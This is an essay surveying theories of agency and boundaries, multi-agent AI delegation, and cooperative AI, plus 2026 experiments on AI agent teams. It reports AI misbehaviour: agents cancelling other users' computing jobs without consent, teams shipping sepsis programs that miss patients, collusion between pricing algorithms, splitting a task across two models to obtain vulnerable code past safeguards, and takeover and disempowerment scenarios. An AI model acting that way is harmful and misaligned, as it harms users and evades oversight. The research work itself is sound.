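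Garrabrant's subagent relation doesn't always distinguish the whole from the part. Suppose Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide. She is a subagent of the team of Alice and Bob, whose only options are cake and pie. But if Alice commits to deciding for herself, her table becomes equivalent to the team's, so the team is also a subagent of Alice. Kulveit's vertical relations need something extra to distinguish the whole from the part.

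Kulveit thinks frames suit actions better than beliefs, goals or intentionality. They meet his same-type requirement, because Ann and her team are both frames. Garrabrant likewise describes frames as a theory of what agents could do, and says that utilities might be added later. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that researchers could then ask whether a group's values match its members', or how many misaligned members it can tolerate.

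Adding utilities to the worlds would give Ann and the team goals, but it still wouldn't identify a cult. A convert who has lost options and someone who has freely made a promise both have tables with fewer rows, and the tables don't record who removed the rows.

### Critch's living systems

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch (2022) begins with living systems instead of agents, since a country with a divided government may not behave much like an agent. He divides the world into four parts. The viscera, $V$, are the inside of the system. The active boundary, $A$, consists of the features that the inside mainly controls, which we can interpret as actions. (In a frame, $A$ was a set of choices.) The passive boundary, $P$, consists of the features that the environment mainly controls, which we can interpret as perceptions. Everything else is the environment, $E$. To count as a living system,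 the viscera and boundary must also make decisions that keep this arrangement going.

Critch calls the boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". An ordinary Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two others statistically. Once an observer knows the blanket, learning about the inside reveals nothing more about the outside. Critch's version is directed because it has separate channels for influence going in and out, and approximate because real boundaries leak. He measures the leaks like this:

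$$\text{Infiltration}=\operatorname{Agg}_t\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfiltration}=\operatorname{Agg}_t\; I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big)$$

The conditional mutual information $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is how much someone who already knows $Z$ learns about $X$ from $Y$. $\operatorname{Agg}$ combines these amounts over time, for example by taking their average or maximum.

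Suppose the water around a cell is salty or fresh at random at each moment, with equal chances. If the inside of the cell reacts only to a receptor on its surface, an observer who knows the receptor's state learns nothing more about the cell's next state from the water, so infiltration is zero. If the salt instead seeps straight through the membrane and determines the cell's next state, the observer learns one extra bit from the water each time, and infiltration averages one bit.

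Critch then describes the system's behaviour with a decision rule,

$$r: V\times A\times P\to\Delta(V\times A),$$

which takes the present viscera, actions and perceptions and gives probabilities for the next viscera and actions. The rule ignores the direct influence of the environment, so it can be perfectly accurate only if infiltration is zero. A system survives, on this account, if its decisions help to keep the same rule accurate in the future. The rule doesn't have to be a good way of making decisions, and it need not involve beliefs or a utility function. Survival also depends on the environment, which must not do anything that makes the rule stop working.

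A boundary alone doesn't make something an agent. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* gives the example of a rock, whose boundaries are clear and outlast those of most living things. Critch's requirement about decisions seems meant to exclude rocks, but his mathematics doesn't specify which rules count as decision rules. The rule "stay as you are" predicts a rock's behavior very well, so the theory would need a stricter definition of a decision to exclude rocks.

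Critch's definition applies to cells, people and countries alike, so it meets the same-type requirement. It describes how each system relates to its surroundings but has no equation connecting a country's decision rule to its citizens' rules. It does offer a way to think about consent. If two single-celled organisms each follow their own decision rule in opening their membranes to exchange DNA, material crosses both boundaries without violating either.

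A cult could also pass this test. A recruiter who persuades someone in conversation acts through that person's senses, so this causes no infiltration. The new convictions become part of the convert's viscera, and the old decision rule may still predict what a person with those convictions will do.

Garrabrant called the work his favourite thing he had read on LessWrong in the past year, but disagreed about some details. He doubted that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts, since both sides or neither side might control some features. Critch suggested using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to assign each feature to one part. That would produce a clean division, but Garrabrant wasn't convinced that the two parts would be natural categories.

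### A fallback for bargaining

Critch first became interested in boundaries because of a gap in bargaining theory. Many bargaining solutions need a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks fail. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) argues that this point isn't fixed, because each side can often affect what the other gets after talks fail. John Nash, who proposed the best-known bargaining solution, had noticed the same problem by 1953.

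Suppose two people are dividing $10 and care only about the money. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If neither would get anything without a deal, they get $5 each. But if the first can credibly threaten to do $4 of damage to the second's house, the disagreement point becomes 0 and −4, and the solution gives the first person $7 and the second $3.

Strong walls, or a rule against attacking people's homes, would restore the equal split. Critch therefore proposes finding the disagreement point by looking for boundaries, starting with a physical barrier that lets each side disengage and use its own resources. If there isn't one, a social convention may protect each side. If there is no convention either, the sides might respect the boundaries they would have agreed on before knowing which position they would occupy.

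This would help with Ngo's worry about members who want to leave a coalition, by defining what they could keep. It works less well for parts that, unlike an employee, can't leave, such as a liver cell or a person's desire for food.

Critch treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. Outsiders can detect a boundary by measuring how information flows, while they have to infer preferences from behaviour. He therefore expects very different systems to agree more easily on respecting boundaries than on other values, and suspects that a theorem to this effect could be proved.

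Some AI safety researchers hope to use boundaries to specify what an AI must not do. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) describes the researcher davidad's plan for an AI to protect people's boundaries without having to learn all their values. The plan could cover violence and pandemics, but probably not cancer, which happens inside a person's boundary. Cancer is also one of Kulveit's examples of conflict between a whole and its parts.

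A commenter on the compilation objected that crossing a boundary can be right, as when a surgeon operates, and that an AI could do terrible harm while respecting boundaries. For example, it might run the whole economy until people forgot how to do it themselves, and then stop. The compilation's author replied that the patient consents to surgery, and that stopping would be a kind of theft if the AI had promised to keep people supplied. This reply depends on the promise, because an AI that had made none could let everyone starve without crossing a boundary.

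### Boundaries, frames and active inference

Critch describes his boundaries as "almost exactly the same concept" as the boundaries in Cartesian frames. He sees two main differences. He is interested in living things even when they don't act like agents, and he wants boundaries that can bend or open over time, while a frame's boundary is fixed. His formal definition resembles a frame extended through time, with the agent split into viscera and boundary.

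In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), written partly in response to Critch, Garrabrant prefers to reserve "boundary" for dividing up physical space and "frame" for separating the features of the world. For example, a company's boundary might run around its offices, while a frame can treat the company's choice of prices as belonging to the agent without giving that choice a location. He also objects to basing the theory on objects that persist through time, since frames are meant to derive time from something more basic.

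Kulveit commented on the first post that Friston and his colleagues had already explained why boundaries matter for living systems, as had researchers on autopoiesis (how living systems produce and maintain themselves). Critch agreed about the references, but replied that economists and game theorists hadn't absorbed the idea. The two claims are compatible, since Critch's definition has close precedents but he aimed his bargaining argument at a different field. He later found a nearly identical division of the world in a 2022 textbook on active inference by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston. The textbook also applies this division to communities.

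He still rejects the textbook's assumption that a living system minimises free energy. Critch gives three reasons:

- Many organisms settle for what is good enough and don't optimise.
- Organisms can bargain with each other to save energy, then spend it on goals of their own, which a theory of energy minimisers would miss.
- Organisms probably exist because they tend to preserve themselves as decision-makers, not because they minimise surprise.

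Critch's second reason seems to confuse two kinds of energy, since an organism can minimise free energy while burning many calories. The third difference may be smaller than it looks, because a fixed prior about staying alive would lead an organism to protect itself. The first reason is more serious, because a system that stops at "good enough" isn't strictly minimising anything, unless its expectations already allow for a range of acceptable results.

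### Finding the boundary

An AI would have to find boundaries before it could respect them. Critch's formulas refer to the complete state of the world, which no AI could measure. They also assume that someone has already divided that state into viscera, boundary and environment.

Movement also makes boundaries hard to define. A person walking through a city reacts to what she meets, so no fixed set of locations can serve as her boundary. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) treats this as solvable and suggests looking for patterns that stay the same as the agent moves, perhaps with Slot Attention, a neural network method for separating a scene into objects. It also notes that all real boundaries leak information, which Critch's approximate definition already allows. The suggestion is reasonable, but separating a scene into objects is easier than finding the boundary of a company, which has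 no single shape to follow.

Another approach is to look for agents by experiment. DeepMind (2022) defines agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change, and gives a procedure for testing this. If someone moves the cheese in a maze, a mouse learns a new route, while a rock does nothing differently. This definition excludes rocks more clearly than Critch's does. But an experimenter still has to choose which variables to change and measure, and nobody can run such experiments freely on a country.

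In today's AI agents, engineers draw one of the boundaries. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a language model produces text and a separate program, the runtime, turns that text into actions, stores memories, enforces permissions and controls when the system stops. In some ways this gives the model a screen and controller like Alexei's. But the boundary doesn't settle where the agent ends, because the same model can be reliable or erratic depending on the runtime around it. In Garrabrant's sense, the model is a subagent of the combined system, and the runtime is part of the model's environment.

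The division lets developers record what passes between the two parts, restrict the model's tools and run its code in isolation. But the model can use information about memory or permissions only if the runtime puts it into text, and a small improvement to the runtime can unlock abilities that tests of the earlier system missed. Developers could move memory and stopping decisions into the model, which might make it more robust in tasks with a lot of feedback. According to the paper, the resulting agents would probably be harder to constrain and audit.

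## Many humans and many AIs: multi-multi alignment and cooperative AI

Two years before his posts on boundaries, Critch was working on the more practical question of what would happen if researchers learned to build an AI that does what one person wants, and many people each had one.

### Four kinds of delegation

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) describe the relationship between people and AI systems as delegation. They divide it into four cases, each named by the number of humans (single or multi) followed by the number of AI systems.

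| Case | Example |
|---|---|
| Single/single | One person uses one AI assistant |
| Single/multi | One person runs a fleet of delivery robots |
| Multi/single | A committee oversees one powerful AI system |
| Multi/multi | Competing investors trade through their own algorithms |

An institution can count as a single human here if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when that is reasonable, a question close to Kulveit's about when a group counts as an agent.

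Most alignment research has dealt with the single/single case. Critch and Krueger call it the "first and simplest prerequisite" for living safely with highly intelligent AI, but they don't expect it to remain the only case for long. Suppose a laboratory builds a powerful system that does exactly what its owner wants. Outsiders will want a share of control, and the creators may disagree about how to use it once the stakes are high. The laboratory can make money by selling copies, and its rivals have good reason to build their own. Many people will soon be delegating to many systems that engineers designed to serve one user each, without studying how the systems would affect each other.

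Progress on the first case can therefore make the last one worse. The research is useful for both, but it also lets companies release products earlier, perhaps before anyone understands how those products interact. Critch and Krueger's example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing investors' trading algorithms contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices.

They also give the case for optimism. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem, and engineers settled the internet's basic protocols without a formal hierarchy. People might coordinate their use of powerful AI in the same way, with no new technical tools. Critch and Krueger don't predict which view will be right, but they argue it is wise to prepare before the tools are needed.

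They prefer "delegation" to "alignment" partly because it is unclear what alignment means for a group of AI systems. It could mean that each system is aligned with its own user, or that the whole group is aligned with everyone. They also warn against treating several AI systems as one agent, even when all of them serve the same person, because this hides the work of dividing responsibilities and deciding how much freedom each system should have. Instead, they propose developing a counterpart to utility theory for cooperating groups, with explicit messages between members and norms that limit what each may do. This resembles the theory Kulveit wants, except that the group's goal comes from the human it serves, and the group has no goals of its own, including any about its members.

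### Alignment interfaces

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group starts from what it calls alignment interfaces, the boundaries between two systems with different goals, such as an AI and its developers, or a laboratory and a government. Researchers usually study one interface and set the others aside. For example, they may try to align the first very powerful AI with its creators and assume it will then help solve the political problems.

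Kulveit's group thinks problems at different interfaces probably interact strongly. Suppose a company builds a narrow AI that is very good at understanding and persuading people, and the AI does just what the company wants. The interface between the company and the AI works well, but the AI could influence elections, and through them how governments regulate AI.

The group considers Critch and Krueger's "multi-multi" programme and parts of Eric Drexler's picture of AI as an ecosystem of specialised services to be among the work closest to its own. It adds the idea that a state, a firm or a movement is an agent that acts on its own members. In the four delegation cases, a firm is a stakeholder whose wishes an AI should serve. But a firm might want more loyal employees, and an AI could fully satisfy that wish by manipulating them. The group notes that these superagents often have more power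 than any individual, and expects them to keep that power if AI develops gradually, while machines take over more of the work inside them.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the whole approach in a comment on the group's 2022 announcement. He considered the interface between developers and one AI "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal, and vastly qualitatively different" from every other, and said nobody had a plan for building a superhuman AI that wouldn't kill everyone. In his view, stopping an employee from selling the code is a security problem, getting governments to understand the situation is a political one, and the skills needed for either have almost nothing to do with the technical problem. He worried that a diagram showing all the interfaces side by side would let people work on the easier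 ones and believe they were helping with the hard one. He did not object to AI governance work itself, since it could better prepare the world to use a technical breakthrough if one came.

Kulveit replied that he and Yudkowsky had a deeper disagreement, about what he called continuity. He thought Yudkowsky imagined a sharp line between weak AI systems, which can't help with alignment, and strong ones, which could help but would kill us by default. Kulveit expected mostly gradual change. With good enough methods for inspecting and overseeing AI, he thought, people could notice the danger and slow down in time. Politics would already have become strange by then, and even the most powerful AI would be much weaker than the rest of the world, which would resist a takeover. The task would then be to keep an ecosystem of AI systems and institutions safe. Kulveit thought mathematics could help, as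 the theory of nuclear deterrence helped prevent nuclear war.

Another commenter said that this argument combined at least three claims under one name: that models that behave very differently also have very different designs, that AI will advance slowly, and that some models will be strong enough to help with alignment but too weak to threaten humanity. Any of these could be true without the others. A different commenter shared Yudkowsky's reaction but didn't think the dispute depended on continuity. Kulveit admitted that he had skipped several steps, then sketched some of them. For example, if firms and states gradually hand their thinking over to AI systems, technical details of how those systems deliberate together will affect how the world coordinates.

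A colleague of Kulveit's replied differently, saying that we don't really know what the goal of alignment is. Someone who looks only at developers and one AI may have a minimal idea of success, roughly "not losing right away". If people's values change in many small steps, each of which they endorse at the time, but the final result would disgust us today, it isn't obvious whether that counts as winning. Knowing whether an AI obeys its developers won't settle the question.

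Yudkowsky's case depends on a dangerous AI arriving before institutions can respond to it. If that happens, the colleague's question about success hardly matters, because humanity won't survive. Kulveit's case requires that progress is gradual, that no one gains a decisive advantage, and that work on one interface helps with others. He explains in his reply why the other interfaces would matter in a gradual transition, but he doesn't show that they are similar to the technical problem or comparably hard. Critch and Krueger's argument is easier to defend, since they accept that the single/single problem comes first and claim only that the others will follow quickly.

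*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Kulveit co-wrote, describes a danger that doesn't require a sudden takeover. It cites Critch and Krueger's report, and identifies its own scenario with a risk that Critch and Stuart Russell described in 2023. In that scenario, competition pushes institutions to automate their work and to deal mainly with other automated institutions, because both are faster. People gradually lose control, until an economy that no longer needs them makes the world unlivable for them. Here, Kulveit's concern about institutions acting against their members is the same as Critch's concern about many interacting AI systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption could fail if the same process damaged the institutions that pay for the progress.

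### Cooperative AI

Researchers in cooperative AI study the abilities that agents need in order to work together. Allan Dafoe and colleagues, in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), list four:

- understanding what others believe, want and can do
- communicating, even when there is mistrust
- making commitments that remove the temptation to break an agreement
- building institutions, from informal norms to legal systems

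Wentworth and Lorell's pizza contract assumed the third ability, since both men simply kept their promises. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that agents can use these abilities to exclude others, and that some of these abilities are close to those needed for coercion.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), which Kulveit co-authored, distinguishes three failure modes by what the agents want and what we want from them. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate although they share a goal. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate where they should compete, as when pricing algorithms jointly keep prices high.

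Seven risk factors can lead to these failures. Agents may have private information, or be unable to make promises that others trust. Small changes may spread through a network of agents, and agents that adapt to each other may get into feedback loops. Competition may favour harmful traits, and large numbers of agents create new openings for attackers. The seventh factor is emergent agency. A remedy for one problem can create another. For example, the ability to make credible promises helps honest traders, but it also helps ransomware gangs, because victims are more likely to pay if they trust the gang to restore their data.

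### Emergent agency

Emergent agency is the risk factor closest to Kulveit's superagents. Hammond and colleagues use the term for goals or capabilities that a group has and its members lack. For example, a termite colony can build a mound, though no single termite can. Like Kulveit, they use Dennett's test for goals, so the colony may have the goal of building a mound even if no termite does.

Something similar could happen with AI. A social network might use many moderation bots, some of which increase engagement while others filter out unpopular posts. Together they might steer users toward certain political opinions, even though no bot has that aim. A group of AIs could also come to protect itself if its members relied on one another to finish their tasks.

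Some abilities of a group are not emergent in this sense. In one experiment Hammond and colleagues describe, a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them each produced vulnerable code on request less than 3% of the time. A person who split the work between the two models succeeded 43% of the time. Hammond and colleagues treat this as an accumulation of separate abilities, not as emergence. They call their discussion of emergent agency speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

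They are mainly interested in how a group's goals arise from its members, while Kulveit also asks how the group then affects those members. Hammond and colleagues could classify the example from Kulveit's group, in which a team and its company compete for employees' loyalty, as a conflict between two agents with different goals. But the team and the company are both made of the people they are competing for. If the team wins, the employees want different things, and the team becomes more of an agent while the company becomes less of one. An ordinary game-theoretic model begins with a fixed list of players and fixed preferences, but in this contest both can change.

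### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced AI agents as still relatively rare. By late 2026 such groups had become a standard way to run long tasks, and OpenAI used many agents for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Two studies from that autumn tested whether a group of agents behaves as well as one agent doing the same job.

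*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. In Critch and Krueger's terms, this is a move from single/single to single/multi delegation. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

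Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, wrote programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the programs the model wrote alone. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. On a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

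Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the work and were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, a single agent had an advantage of about 24 points over a team, which fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. But for the recommender, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

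Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This brought the sepsis teams back to the single-agent level. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might respond differently.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent acting for all users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. This amounts to comparing multi/single with multi/multi delegation. The paper's 77 scenarios covered four settings where users share something scarce. The table gives results for three of these settings, with agents that could message each other.

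| Setting and measure | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes: share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
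| | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed group orders or bookings, and one user made a special request, such as only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. The user's agent nearly always passed the request on, but the agent placing the order had often not yet received the message when it paid. Blocking payment until that agent had read its messages led 73% of failed Opus 5 runs to succeed, compared with 46% when they were simply run again.

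The causes varied between settings. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often had all the facts about an urgent patient but booked a later day rather than move a routine appointment. Clearer instructions raised the team's success rate to 95%, above that of the single agent.

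A group could also do well in ways that harmed a member. When agents running on GPT and Qwen models shared a computing budget, they cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Anyone who judged the teams only by total output would have counted the interference as an improvement.

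Tests of a single agent are therefore a poor guide to how a group of such agents will behave. The gap between single-agent and group results can be large or small for the same model, depending on the task, and some well-organised teams did better than one agent. Developers would have to test the team itself, with its real division of work and communication channels.

Neither study tested whether a team is itself an agent. A sepsis team might miss patients because nobody is looking after the whole program, or because the team as a whole pursues a goal of its own, such as saving money. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing the task and checking whether a goal for the team predicts its response better than the members' separate instructions do. The evidence on diffusion of responsibility favours the first explanation. If that explanation is right, these teams are less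 like superagents than their shared task suggests.
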